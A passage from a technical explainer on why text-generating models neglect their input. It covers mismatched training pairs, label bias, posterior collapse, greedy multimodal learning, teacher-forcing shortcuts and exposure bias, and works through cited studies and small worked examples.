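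A model may neglect its input because the signal is weak. If a blurred scan settles only a tenth of the 3 bits, using it lowers the loss by just 0.025 bits per token. Another possible cause is a shortage of paired data. Many systems start from a text generator already trained on far more text than the pairs contain, so they only have to learn the link to the input from the pairs. With few pairs, a model can also lower its training loss by memorising which report goes with which scan, which doesn't help with new scans. This explanation fits Voita and colleagues' finding that the source's share rises with the amount of training data. Similarly, Andor, Alberti and colleagues (2016) say in *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* that giving taggers and parsers more of the input may require more training data and more powerful learning algorithms.

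Limited capacity and imperfect optimisation could have a similar effect. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,024 tokens has a loss of 10 bits per token, or 120 bits for the invented report. Learning the language statistics alone reduces the loss to 12 bits, and learning to read the scan reduces it to 9. Language accounts for 108 of the 111 bits that training can remove, or 97%. A small model gains most by using its capacity for language, and training may stall before the model learns to remove the last 3 bits by reading the scan.

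### Pairs that don't belong together

The training data can also teach a model to discount its input. Collections of sentence pairs from the web contain some pairs in which the target has nothing to do with the source. Suppose a fraction $r$ of the targets are random texts of the usual kind. A model that fits this data exactly learns

$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = (1-r)\,p^*(y \mid x) + r\,p(y)$$

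which mixes the correct prediction with the language prior. The weight of the prior changes as the text goes on, because the prefix is evidence about whether the pair is a mismatch. By Bayes' rule, the weight at position $t$ is

$$w_t = \frac{r\,p(y_{<t})}{r\,p(y_{<t}) + (1-r)\,p^*(y_{<t} \mid x)}$$

Suppose 12% of the reports in the earlier example belong to a different patient's scan. At the first word, the prior has a weight of 12%. If the scan clearly shows a nodule and the report begins "The scan shows a nodule", the weight falls to about 3%, because that finding is four times as likely with this scan as without it. If the report instead begins "The scan shows a fracture", the weight rises to 97%, assuming a correctly paired report would say this only once in a thousand times. The model then almost guesses which side the finding is on, even if the scan shows it plainly. This is the best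 prediction given the training data, since a report that contradicts the scan probably belongs to another scan.

A small rate of mismatched pairs should therefore do little harm while the prefix agrees with the input, but a lot once it doesn't. This assumes the model fits its data perfectly, so a real one may behave differently.

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, tested the effect of mismatched pairs. They started with 160,000 German-English sentence pairs and added 21,000 mismatched ones, about 12% of the total. They trained one model on the clean data and four on data with different patterns of mismatch, then checked by hand how each model translated 21 particular sentences. The table gives the results for German to English.

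| Added pairs | BLEU on the ordinary test set | Result on the 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | No hallucinations |
| Different sources, different targets | 33.75 | 7 hallucinations |
| Different sources, 21 targets repeated 1,000 times each | 33.26 | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copies of a training target |
| The 21 sources repeated 1,000 times each, different targets | 34.03 | 16 repetitive hallucinations |
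| 21 mismatched pairs repeated 1,000 times each | 33.89 | The wrong training target every time |

The ordinary test score hardly changed, and three of the four models trained with mismatched pairs scored slightly higher than the clean model. The damage was obvious on the 21 sentences. The model trained with repeated targets translated a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation as one about a football player's victory. From English to German, the models produced fewer hallucinations (3, 2 and 10 for the middle three patterns), but the clean model again produced none.

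In the repeated-source data, each source appeared with 1,000 unrelated targets. The source gave no information about which target would follow, so the best prediction was the language prior for the added sentences. The model produced strings such as "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades". In the repeated-pair data, each source always appeared with the same wrong target. The model used the source to retrieve that target, so its output was just as wrong but depended entirely on the input.

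The experiment shows that mismatched pairs can cause hallucinations, but among training pairs similar to the test sentences, the mismatched share was nearly 100%, not 12%. The added sentences came from a different collection from the 160,000 clean pairs, and the 21 test sentences were of the same kind as the added ones. The models could have learned to rely less on the source only when it resembled the added data, which would explain why the ordinary test score held up. Mismatches scattered evenly through the data might have a weaker but broader effect. The exact counts are also unreliable because the experiment used only 21 test sentences and one model per pattern.

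Mismatched pairs can multiply when one system's translations become training data for another. Raunak and colleagues had their models translate the clean training sources again and counted suspect translations with an automatic detector. The detector looks for translations that have low similarity to their source and that either repeat themselves or occur with several sources. It flagged 41 pairs in the original data, 120 in the clean model's translations and 688 in those of the model trained with repeated targets. The detector is crude and missed many of the repetitive outputs, but the rise from 120 to 688 is still large. The next system would learn from these pairs unless someone removed them, for instance by looking for targets that a language model predicts better than the translation system does.

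### Label bias and explaining away

Another possible cause is that these models are locally normalised, so the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1 at every step. A globally normalised model instead scores complete outputs and converts the scores into probabilities once, at the end.

Andor and colleagues illustrate the difference with a labelling task that has only two examples. The input "a b c" has the labels A B C, and "a b e" has the labels A D E. Suppose a locally normalised model must label each symbol before it reads the next. At "b", the input so far doesn't determine whether B or D is correct, so the model might give each a probability of 0.5. If the third symbol is "c", D was wrong, but the probabilities of all sequences with D must still add up to 0.5. And if only E followed D in training, the model may continue from D to E whatever the third symbol is.

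For every such model,

$$p(\text{A B C} \mid \text{a b c}) + p(\text{A D E} \mid \text{a b e}) \le 1$$

although a perfect model would give both a probability of 1. A globally normalised model can come as close to this as we like, even if each part of its score uses only the symbols read so far. Let it award one point for every pair of adjacent labels that occurred in training and one for every match between a symbol and a label that occurred. For "a b c", the sequence A B C gets five points and no other sequence gets more than four. If each point counts for enough, A B C receives almost all the probability. Letting the local model look one symbol ahead solves this example, but a longer run of b's defeats any fixed amount of lookahead.

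This weakness is called label bias. Klein and Manning describe it in *Conditional Structure versus Conditional Estimation in NLP Models* as a form of explaining away, in which one sufficient cause makes another seem unnecessary. If the previous label already accounts for the current one, the model effectively ignores the word it is labeling.

When Klein and Manning examined a real part-of-speech tagger, they found the opposite. In "All the indexes dove", the tagger labelled "All" as an ordinary determiner, like "the", although two determiners in a row are rare. The word "the" had only one possible label, so the label before it made no difference. When they hid the words that had only one possible label, the tagger's error rate fell from 10.8% to 9.5%. Words predicted labels much more sharply than labels predicted each other, so the tagger neglected the preceding labels, an effect they call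 observation bias. Local normalisation alone doesn't determine which type of evidence a model neglects.

In text generation, the prefix often predicts the next token better than the input does. Yu (2017), in *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks*, applies the idea of explaining away to translation, where a highly predictable prefix can make the source seem unnecessary. Yu does not measure this effect separately, but uses it to argue for noisy-channel decoding, which favours outputs from which the input can be predicted. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) lists sequence-to-sequence models among those that may suffer from label bias, and adds that the problem is worse when the model has only part of the input.

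That condition matters because an ordinary encoder-decoder model reads the whole input before it writes anything. In the labelling example, it would have read the third symbol, "c" or "e", before choosing between B and D. Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, point out that with a powerful enough encoder, locally and globally normalised models can represent the same distributions. The classical proof therefore doesn't apply to most translation or captioning systems, but it can still apply to a live transcription system that has to write before the speaker has finished.

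They tested this on a task with 1,284 possible grammatical labels per word. When the encoder had read only as far as the current word, the globally normalised model labelled 85.5% of words correctly and the locally normalised one 83.4%. With access to the whole sentence, they scored 92.6% and 92.8%, so the advantage of global normalisation disappeared, as the theory predicts. However, the advantage on partial input appeared with only one of the two ways of initialising the models, and with the other the two types were level.

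A model that can't see the following words lacks useful information, however it normalises its scores, so most of the improvement from 83.4% to 92.8% isn't evidence of label bias either.

Being able to represent the right distribution doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. Explaining away can still slow learning when the whole input is available. If $s$ is the score of the correct token before the softmax and $p$ is its probability, then

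$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s} = -(1-p)$$

Suppose a model already gives "York" a probability of 0.95 after "New". The strength of the correction is then 0.05, compared with 0.75 for a word with a probability of 0.25, so training does little to connect "York" in the source with "York" in the translation. When the source contains "New Jersey", the same preference for "York" produces a larger error and a stronger correction. Explaining away is therefore most likely to persist when few training examples have a misleading prefix.

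Training on one token at a time can cause other errors even when the model has the full input. Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, found that a chat system trained on billions of examples systematically favoured short replies. Only the first token's loss directly separates a long correct reply from a one-token wrong reply that starts differently. Each later token lowers the long reply's total probability, especially if there are many good ways to continue. A low loss per token therefore does not guarantee that the most probable complete output is right. This fault is different from ignoring the input, although a short stock reply may make it look as if the model ignored the input.

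### Posterior collapse

In the radiology example, using the scan lowers the loss. In a variational autoencoder for text, a related type of model, using the extra information may not lower the loss at all. Here the extra information is a code $z$. An encoder turns a sentence $y$ into $z$, and a decoder reconstructs the sentence from it. The code isn't supplied with the training data, so the model has to learn it, ideally so that it captures properties of the whole sentence, such as topic and style.

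*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) found that in nearly all straightforward training runs, the decoder ignored the encoder's code and behaved like an ordinary language model. The encoder's distribution over codes, known as the posterior, became the same for every sentence, which is called posterior collapse.

The training objective helps to explain it. Computing the exact probability of a sentence would require a sum over all possible codes, so training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm, called the evidence lower bound. Equivalently, it minimises

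$$L(y) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid y)}\big[-\log_2 p(y \mid z)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid y)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the sentence given its code. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution $q(z \mid y)$ is from a prior distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every sentence. A code that distinguishes between sentences must depart from this prior, which increases the second term.

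To see whether the code is worth its cost, average both terms over the data. The first can't fall below $H(Y \mid Z)$, which equals $H(Y) - I(Z;Y)$, where $H(Y)$ is the lowest average loss possible without a code. The second splits into two parts, as McCarthy, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Variational Neural Machine Translation by Promoting Mutual Information*, show for a translation model:

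$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z \mid y)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(Z;Y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q(z)$ is the average distribution of codes over all sentences. Adding the two terms gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \ge H(Y) - I(Z;Y) + I(Z;Y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \ge H(Y)$$

Each bit that the code removes from the first term adds at least one bit to the second. A decoder that can match the true distribution of sentences already reaches $H(Y)$ without a code, so adding one cannot lower the total. If we treat the 12-word report as a sentence to encode, it takes 12 bits without a code. A code for the finding and the side reduces the wording to 9 bits but takes at least 3 bits itself, so the total is still at least 12.

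That is a tie at best, and Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, explain why the code usually loses. The same objective can be written as

$$L(y) = -\log_2 p(y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid y)\,\|\,p(z \mid y)\big)$$

The last term is the encoder's error in approximating $p(z \mid y)$, the distribution over codes that the decoder implies for a given sentence. If the decoder ignores the code, this distribution is the prior, which the encoder can match exactly. If the decoder uses the code, the distribution is usually too complicated for the encoder to match, and the error adds to the loss. A model with a strong enough decoder should therefore learn to ignore the code even when it is optimised perfectly.

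Bowman and colleagues' results on newspaper text fit this account. They used special training techniques to make the autoencoder use its code at all. An ordinary language model had an average loss of 100 on test sentences, and the autoencoder had 101, including 2 for the code. When they hid the previous words from both decoders, the language model's loss rose to 135, while the autoencoder's rose only to 125, including 15 for the code. Using the code therefore lowered the total loss only when the previous words were hidden. *Learning to Drop Out* (Miladinović, Shridhar and colleagues, 2022) similarly describes collapse as a case where the prefix gives so much information about the next token that the code is nearly redundant.

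Real decoders don't match the true distribution of sentences, however, so a code could still help them. Bowman and colleagues suggest that the decoder first learns whatever is easiest without the code, and that almost no training signal reaches the encoder after that. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) also attributes the decoder's neglect of the code to the course of training. In a small synthetic experiment, the decoder began to use the code, but the encoder adapted too slowly and the decoder went back to ignoring the code.

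When the encoder was updated more often early in training, the model kept using its code and predicted new text better than ordinary language models did. The objective was unchanged, so in these experiments collapse was a poor solution that training got stuck in, even though a better one was available. The penalty for using the code may not be the only reason training gets stuck. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with Levenshtein Variational Autoencoder* (2020) cites earlier work by Lucas and colleagues, which found that this can happen even when training maximises the exact probability of the data.

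Unlike a code, an observed input adds no penalty to the objective. A captioning or translation model minimises only $-\log_2 p(y \mid x)$, so using the scan reduces the loss on the report from 12 bits to 9. Learning to use it takes data and capacity, but no term in the loss cancels the benefit. The same is true of a code whose penalty applies whether or not the decoder uses it. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) describes such a model and shows that its best possible decoder uses the code, no matter how powerful the decoder is.

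In a standard version of McCarthy and colleagues' Romanian-to-English translation model, the decoder received both an observed input, the source sentence, and a code. The loss term that penalizes information in the code fell to 0.001, so the code carried almost no information. The model still scored 34.16 BLEU, close to the 34.73 of a system without a code, which it could not have done without using the source. The comparison between the source and the code isn't quite even, because the source already contained most of what the decoder needed, so the code had little to add.

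## In what order does training learn the language and the input?

A model may fail to use its input because it learns the language first and the input only later, or never. Voita and colleagues studied this in an English-to-French translation model trained on one million sentence pairs. They used relevance propagation to compute the source's share at many points in training, averaged over sentence positions.

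The share first fell, then rose, then settled. Most of the change happened during the fall, when the model also came to rely on fewer source and prefix tokens. As the share rose, the model relied on more tokens again. After about 20,000 training batches, it already relied on nearly the same tokens as it did at the end of training. A model trained on 20 million pairs went through a further, very slow stage that changed little.

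Relevance propagation divides up whatever score the network produces, so even an untrained network, which can't translate, has a source share. The initial fall in that share therefore doesn't mean that the model first used the source and then unlearned it.

In *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) examined the translations that models produced during training to find out what the models were learning. They used 5.8 million English-German and 2.5 million English-Russian sentence pairs, training on two thirds of each set and keeping the rest for analysis. They scored the output with simple language models that predict each token from the one to four tokens before it. They also measured BLEU and how much the word order differed from the source's.

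For the first 500 updates, the English-to-Russian model produced only the ten most frequent tokens. It then produced frequent pairs and triples, and later longer stock phrases. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 updates, the output scored better under the two-token language model than under the five-token one, so short fragments were typical of Russian but longer stretches were not necessarily fluent. Words related to the source then began to appear among the stock phrases.

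BLEU was already good after 20,000 updates, a quarter of the way through training. Early on, the translations followed the source almost word by word. Between 40,000 and 80,000 updates, BLEU rose by only 0.4, but the word order kept moving away from the source's. In one example, the phrase "axis configuration" could not keep its English word order in Russian, and the model at first left out "configuration".

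The two accounts fit together as follows, although the stages are less sharply separated in the output than in the source share.

| Stage | Source share | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| First | Falls | Frequent tokens, then frequent phrases |
| Second | Rises quickly | Increasingly accurate, close to word by word |
| Third | Changes little | Similar BLEU, more complex changes of word order |

Voita and colleagues found the same order of learning in a recurrent network and in a decoder-only Transformer, which received source and target as one continuous text. Output from early in training probably exaggerates how much of the language the model had learned, because searching for the most probable translation favours common phrases. Even the fully trained models' translations scored higher under the simple language models than human translations did.

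The first stage was short in these systems. By 6,000 updates the translations were sensible enough for the researchers to start measuring word order. Ignoring the source greatly raises a translation model's loss, so training pushes the model strongly towards using it. Models can take much longer to learn to use the less important parts of an input. Voita and colleagues cite earlier work in which a translation model's agreement with the surrounding sentences kept improving after BLEU had stopped rising. Stopping training when BLEU levelled off would have produced a model that used those sentences less.

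### Why the first stage can last

In an encoder-decoder model, cross-attention adds a vector to the decoder's state, which we can write as $V e(x)$, where $e(x)$ is the encoder's output and $V$ is the set of weights through which the decoder reads it. How much training corrects each factor depends on the other. If the encoder's output has no useful relation to the target words yet, the corrections to $V$ point in different directions for different examples and largely cancel. If $V$ is small, hardly any correction reaches the encoder. Neither part can improve much until the other does, while the decoder can learn from the prefix immediately.

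A very small linear network shows how long this wait can be. Let $a$ be a number that stands for the evidence in the prefix, $b$ one that stands for the evidence in the input, and $y$ the number to predict. Both $a$ and $b$ have mean 0 and variance 1. Each passes through two weights of its own before the network adds the results:

$$\hat{y} = v_a u_a\, a + v_b u_b\, b$$

Write $w_a = v_a u_a$ and $w_b = v_b u_b$ for the strengths of the two paths. Suppose the two weights in each path start out equal, small and positive, and training reduces the squared error in very small steps. The strengths then change according to

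$$\frac{dw_a}{dt} = 2w_a\,(c_a - w_a - \rho w_b), \qquad \frac{dw_b}{dt} = 2w_b\,(c_b - w_b - \rho w_a)$$

$c_a$ and $c_b$ are the averages of $ya$ and $yb$, which measure how well each kind of evidence predicts the target by itself, and $\rho$ is the correlation between $a$ and $b$. Each bracket is what its path could still contribute, and the factor in front is the path's current strength. A path that the network hardly uses therefore learns slowly.

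If both strengths start at a tiny value $\varepsilon$ and $c_a$ is larger than $c_b$, the prefix path grows faster. It reaches full strength after a time of about

$$T_a \approx \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2c_a}$$

By then $w_a$ is close to $c_a$, and the bracket for the input has shrunk from $c_b$ to $c_b - \rho c_a$. As long as this is still positive, the input path reaches full strength at time $T_b$, where

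$$\frac{T_b}{T_a} \approx 1 + \frac{c_a - c_b}{c_b - \rho c_a}$$

The period between $T_a$ and $T_b$ is a unimodal phase, in which the network predicts from one kind of evidence although both are useful. With $c_a = 1$ and $c_b = 0.5$, the network takes twice as long to learn the input as the prefix if the two are uncorrelated, and six times as long if their correlation is 0.4. In the correlated case, the prefix path already accounts for most of what the input could predict, which leaves little error to drive learning from the input. Here explaining away delays learning instead of changing the final solution.

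The order of learning also depends on scale. Multiplying $b$ by 4 does not change the information it contains, but it raises $c_b$ to 2, and the network then learns the input first. A network therefore does not necessarily learn the more useful path first.

Smaller initial weights lengthen the phase. In this network, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles both $T_a$ and $T_b$, and therefore the gap between them. With three weights in each path instead of two, the times are roughly inversely proportional to the initial size of a weight, which makes them far longer.

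The phase also depends on where the paths join. Suppose they share the second weight, so that $\hat{y} = v(u_a a + u_b b)$. Once $v$ has grown to fit the prefix, it amplifies the correction to $u_b$ as well, so the phase is short. In deeper networks, the phase is longer when each path has more separate layers before they join. By this reasoning, an encoder-decoder model should have a longer first stage than a decoder-only model that processes source and target with the same weights from the first layer. Yet Voita and colleagues saw language modelling come first in their decoder-only model too, perhaps because the model still had to learn which source words to attend to.

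In the equations above, the network always learns to use the input eventually. But the unimodal phase can become permanent when a network has more weights than it needs to fit its training data. The average product of $b$ and the remaining error on the training examples drives changes in $w_b$. If $a$ consists of many features instead of one number, the first path may fit every training example exactly, including the noise. The remaining error is then zero, so the input path stops learning. A long unimodal phase makes this more likely because it gives the first path more time to memorise the training examples.

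A text decoder trained on a small collection can do something similar. After a few words, a prefix may occur in only one training text, so the decoder can recall the rest without the input. It can't do this for the first word, which has no prefix, so the input is still useful there. But the decoder then has only a few words per text from which to learn what the input means.

### Classifiers that settle for one input

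Experiments with classifiers have found this kind of neglect in much larger networks. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning in Multi-modal Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two branches, one per input, that exchange information at several layers. They measured how much a branch depended on the other input by replacing the information from that input with its average over the training data and recording the relative loss of accuracy.

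One network classified hand gestures from ordinary video and depth recordings. The video branch lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth information, while the depth branch lost only 1% without the video. Wu and colleagues propose that training is greedy, meaning that the network comes to rely on the input it learns from fastest and does not go on to learn the other.

The neglected input may instead have contained less information. To test this, Wu and colleagues also trained networks on two copies of the same input. Over many runs, the imbalance favoured each copy equally often, so its average was about zero. With two different inputs, it favoured one of them on average. An imbalance can therefore arise in a single run even when both inputs contain the same information, but a consistent preference across runs must come from some difference between the inputs. That difference could be learning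 speed, as Wu and colleagues suggest, or usefulness.

Their better evidence that learning speed matters comes from changing it during training. They estimated how fast the network was learning from each input and added training steps that favoured the slower one. This reduced the average imbalance on gestures from about 0.4 to 0.3, on a scale where 1 means complete reliance on one input. On three-dimensional objects seen from the front and the back, the imbalance fell from about 0.1 to nearly zero.

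Accuracy changed much less, rising from 90.1% to 91.4% on the objects and from 79.8% to 80.2% on the gestures, a difference well within the variation between runs. Ordinary joint training was already slightly better than the best single input on both. The gain was much larger on an artificial task with coloured digits, in which colour predicted the digit in training but hardly at all in testing. A network given only the grey image scored 99%, ordinary joint training scored 45%, and balanced training scored 91%. Greedy learning does most harm when the easier input is misleading. A language prior is usually fairly accurate at test time too, so the harm may be confined to the few tokens where it is wrong.

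Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Modality Competition* that joint training can fail in this way. Their network has one layer of neurons per input and adds the layers' outputs together to choose among many classes. Each input is usually enough to identify the class but occasionally isn't, so a good classifier needs all of them. Under these assumptions, gradient descent learns the features of only some of the inputs, namely those that happen to better match the random starting weights of their neurons.

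A small lead matters so much because, near zero, a neuron's output grows with at least the third power of its incoming signal. With the third power, a neuron whose initial signal is twice as strong receives a correction four times as large. Its lead grows until the neuron has removed most of the error that the other input could have learned from.

They also trained a joint model to classify items from pictures and text, then froze its encoders and tested each one alone. For some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", the picture encoder's accuracy dropped to zero, although a model trained only on pictures had recognised some of these items. This supports the idea that joint training can stop an encoder from learning things it could have learned by itself.

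The two studies disagree about what determines which input a network comes to rely on. Wu and colleagues attribute it mainly to a property of the inputs, while in the proof it is mainly chance. Both can be true, since chance should matter most when the inputs are about equally easy to learn, as with the duplicated inputs. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) offers a different explanation, in which neurons in the layers that combine the inputs mix features from several of them, and networks' tendency to find simple solutions makes the problem worse.

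Several parts of this work don't transfer directly to models that write text. A classifier makes one decision from two complete inputs, while a decoder makes a decision at every position, and its second source of evidence, the prefix, consists of the correct answers to the earlier decisions. At the first position, there is no prefix to compete with the input. The prefix also helps determine which parts of the input the model reads, so, unlike in the linear network and the proof, the two don't make separate contributions that are simply added together.

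Wu and colleagues also trained their networks until they classified every training example correctly, at which point training stops correcting a network that neglects an input. A translation model trained on millions of sentences never reaches zero loss, because most sentences have several good translations. We should therefore expect large text models to neglect their input temporarily more often than permanently, except where paired data are scarce.

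### The Clever Hans cheat

Greedy learning concerns competition between sources of evidence. Teacher forcing adds another difficulty, because the correct prefix can remove the part of the training signal that the model most needs. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with a simple path-finding task.

The graph is a star, with several separate paths leading out from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, along with the start and the goal, and must write the path between them. Suppose the start is 4, the goal is 9, and two of the paths are 4, 7, 2, 9 and 4, 1, 5, 8. To choose 7 rather than 1, the model has to work backwards from 9 to 2 and from 2 to 7. Every later step is easy under teacher forcing, because the model receives the correct previous node, such as 7, and only needs to look up the connection that starts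 with it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it predicts the later nodes with almost no error, so they no longer help it learn the route back from the goal. It must learn the whole backward search from a single token, the first node after the start.

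Learning this search is hard because a partly correct procedure does not improve the prediction. If the search takes five steps and the model could choose among ten operations at each, there are 100,000 combinations, and only the right one predicts the first node reliably. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under assumptions of this kind, that the time needed to learn the search grows exponentially with the number of steps.

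The experiments used two Transformers, a small one trained from scratch and a pretrained GPT-2, as well as Mamba, which has a different architecture. After training on 200,000 graphs, the models reproduced the training paths perfectly. On new graphs of exactly the same shape, they found the right path about as often as picking a branch at random would, which is 20% of the time with five branches.

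Teacher forcing at test time, which always gives the model the correct prefix, would hide most of this failure. With five branches and four nodes after the start, a model that guesses the first node and looks up the other three gets 80% of the nodes right on average.

The researchers confirmed both parts of the explanation. When they gave the models a random neighbour of the start as the first node, almost all the models followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The models' own accuracy on the first node was at chance. They go wrong before they have written any mistake that could mislead them, so the failure isn't exposure bias.

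To remove the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan tried teacherless training. They replaced every answer token in the model's input with the same meaningless symbol but still required the model to predict the whole path. This usually made the task too hard for the models to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned it and could solve new graphs. Predictions of the later nodes improved first, which suggests that the models were working backwards from the goal. In another test, Bachmann and Nagarajan kept teacher forcing but reversed the path, so that each node followed from the previous one by a simple lookup. Accuracy rose greatly, even for models trained from scratch.

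Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, kept both teacher forcing and the usual direction. In part of the training data, they copied some later nodes of the path to just before the difficult first choice and marked them as a preview. The first two rows of the table show accuracy in ordinary generation, and the last row shows accuracy when the model writes its own preview first. The two kinds of preview training differ in whether the copied nodes always come from the same positions.

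| Training and generation | 5 branches, short paths | 20 branches, short paths | 2 branches, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Previews at varying positions, ordinary generation | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Previews at varying positions, model writes a preview | 100% | 100% | 91% |

With previews at fixed positions, the model reached only 57% on the long paths even when it wrote a preview first. Thankaraj and colleagues changed neither the architecture nor the basic training objective, so a model can learn this task through next-token prediction if the training text presents the steps in a helpful order. This narrows the original criticism but doesn't refute it, because the model still performed at chance with ordinary training. They also summarise other replies, which involve training models to predict several tokens at once or to predict backwards from the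 end of a text as well as forwards.

In the star graph task, the model uses the list of connections at every step and ignores only the goal, so its failure is not a case of a language prior overriding the input. The extreme form of the problem may also be uncommon in translation, because a translation model rarely needs a long chain of hidden steps to choose its first word.

A milder form could occur in radiology. Suppose the training reports always state the diagnosis before the findings that support it. Once the model has received the correct diagnosis, it can predict many of the findings from language alone. It then has to learn which details of the scan to look for mostly from predicting the diagnosis, because predicting the findings teaches it less about the scan. Bachmann and Nagarajan make a similar conjecture about stories whose opening depends on events told later, and they note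 that it is hard to test.

### Starting from a pretrained decoder

Many systems attach a new encoder to a decoder pretrained on text. The two studies of translation training do not cover this case, because their models learned language and translation together. Here the decoder has completed the first stage before it receives any input from the encoder, so joint training begins in the unimodal phase.

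The linear network shows when this should slow learning down. Suppose the prefix path starts at its full strength, $w_a = c_a$, and the input path still starts at $\varepsilon$. From the first step, the input can learn only from the error that the prefix leaves, and the time it needs is

$$T_b' \approx \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2(c_b - \rho c_a)}$$

The table compares the two starting points for $c_a = 1$ and $c_b = 0.5$. All times are multiples of $T_a$, the time an untrained prefix path would need.

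| Correlation between prefix and input | Both paths untrained | Prefix path pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

Pretraining the decoder delays learning to use the input if the prefix and the input contain overlapping information, but has no effect on the timing if their information is separate. An untrained network at first uses the input to predict things it could also have predicted from the prefix, and this strengthens the input path. A pretrained decoder can already predict those things from the prefix, so its input path doesn't get that early training.

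Unlike this network, real pretrained decoders already contain detailed representations of meaning. An encoder that learns to connect to them may need far fewer examples than one whose decoder must learn language at the same time. The delay also depends on the encoder. In many vision-language models, the vision encoder is pretrained too, and only the small projection network between it and the decoder starts from random weights. One factor in the input path is then large from the start, so the other receives strong corrections immediately. The delay should be worst when a fluent decoder is paired with an untrained encoder and the signal is weak, as in many attempts to decode text from EEG.

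The failure of the pretrained BART and Pegasus generators on EEG fits this description, but recordings with too little information about the words would produce the same result in any decoder, pretrained or not. In the star-graph task, pretrained GPT-2 and the models trained from scratch all did no better than chance, so pretraining can't have been the cause there.

To isolate the effect of pretraining the decoder, researchers would have to train the same system twice on the same pairs, once with a pretrained decoder and once with a randomly initialised one, and measure how much the input improves predictions throughout training. Comparing ordinary scores would not be enough, because a pretrained decoder will score better from the start even if it never uses the input.

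## What happens when the model continues its own output?

Many researchers suspect that exposure bias, the mismatch between teacher forcing in training and free-running generation in use, makes models rely too much on the prefix. The prefix is always correct in training, so the model learns to rely on it. When the model makes an early mistake in use, it continues from the mistake as if it were correct text instead of relying on the input.

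The training loss does little to discourage this. For a given input, the gap between the true distribution and the model's is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim p^*}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\big)\Big]$$

Each prediction is weighted by how often its prefix occurs in correct text. A prefix that never occurs there has no weight, so the model's behaviour after it depends on how it happens to generalise. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the left side of this equation to argue that teacher forcing isn't a biased objective. A model that brings the gap to zero also generates perfectly on its own, so exposure bias can only hurt an imperfect model.

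The harm from going off track depends on how readily the model recovers. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each token. If it then has a 50% chance of returning to the input at each later token, about 2 tokens in a 100-token text will be off track on average. With a 5% chance of returning, the average is 14, and if the model never returns, it is 37.

### Hallucinations outside the training domain

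Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for this effect in German-to-English systems trained only on medical texts. They tested the systems on medical texts and on laws, software texts, the Koran and film subtitles. Two native German speakers judged the translations, counting one as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source. Depending on the system, 33 to 35% of translations from the unfamiliar domains were hallucinations, compared with 1 to 2% of medical ones.

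The Koran verse "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner" tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. One system translated it as "Do not drive or use machines". "Do not" is a reasonable start, and in a medical leaflet it might well continue that way. A correct beginning that was common in the training data was apparently enough to lead the model away from the source, without any earlier mistake.

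Wang and Sennrich then compared the probabilities the model gives to reference translations and unrelated ones. For sources from the unfamiliar domains, they computed the average token probability at each position in the references and in random sentences of equal length from the medical test set. The references were clearly more probable only in the first few positions. After that, the probabilities were similar, so once the model had produced the opening words of a hallucination, it would give the rest almost as much probability as a correct translation.

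The comparison is flawed because the random sentences were medical and the references weren't. Suppose the source raises the probability of a Koran word from 1% to 10%, while an unrelated medical word has a probability of 10% from the language prior alone. The two words then look equally likely, even though the source made a large difference to one of them. But Wang and Sennrich report similar trends for medical references, where this objection doesn't apply. The main difference was that the first tokens of those references had a much larger lead.

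The size of that lead matters for beam search, the usual way of looking for a probable translation. Beam search keeps the $k$ most probable partial translations at each step and drops the rest. Suppose that after two tokens an unrelated sentence is 18 times less probable than a good translation, but each of its later tokens is 1.2 times as probable. It overtakes the good translation after 16 more tokens, if the search has kept it. If it starts out 1,000 times less probable, it takes 38 tokens instead of 16. A wide beam is more likely to keep such a sentence long enough for it to overtake.

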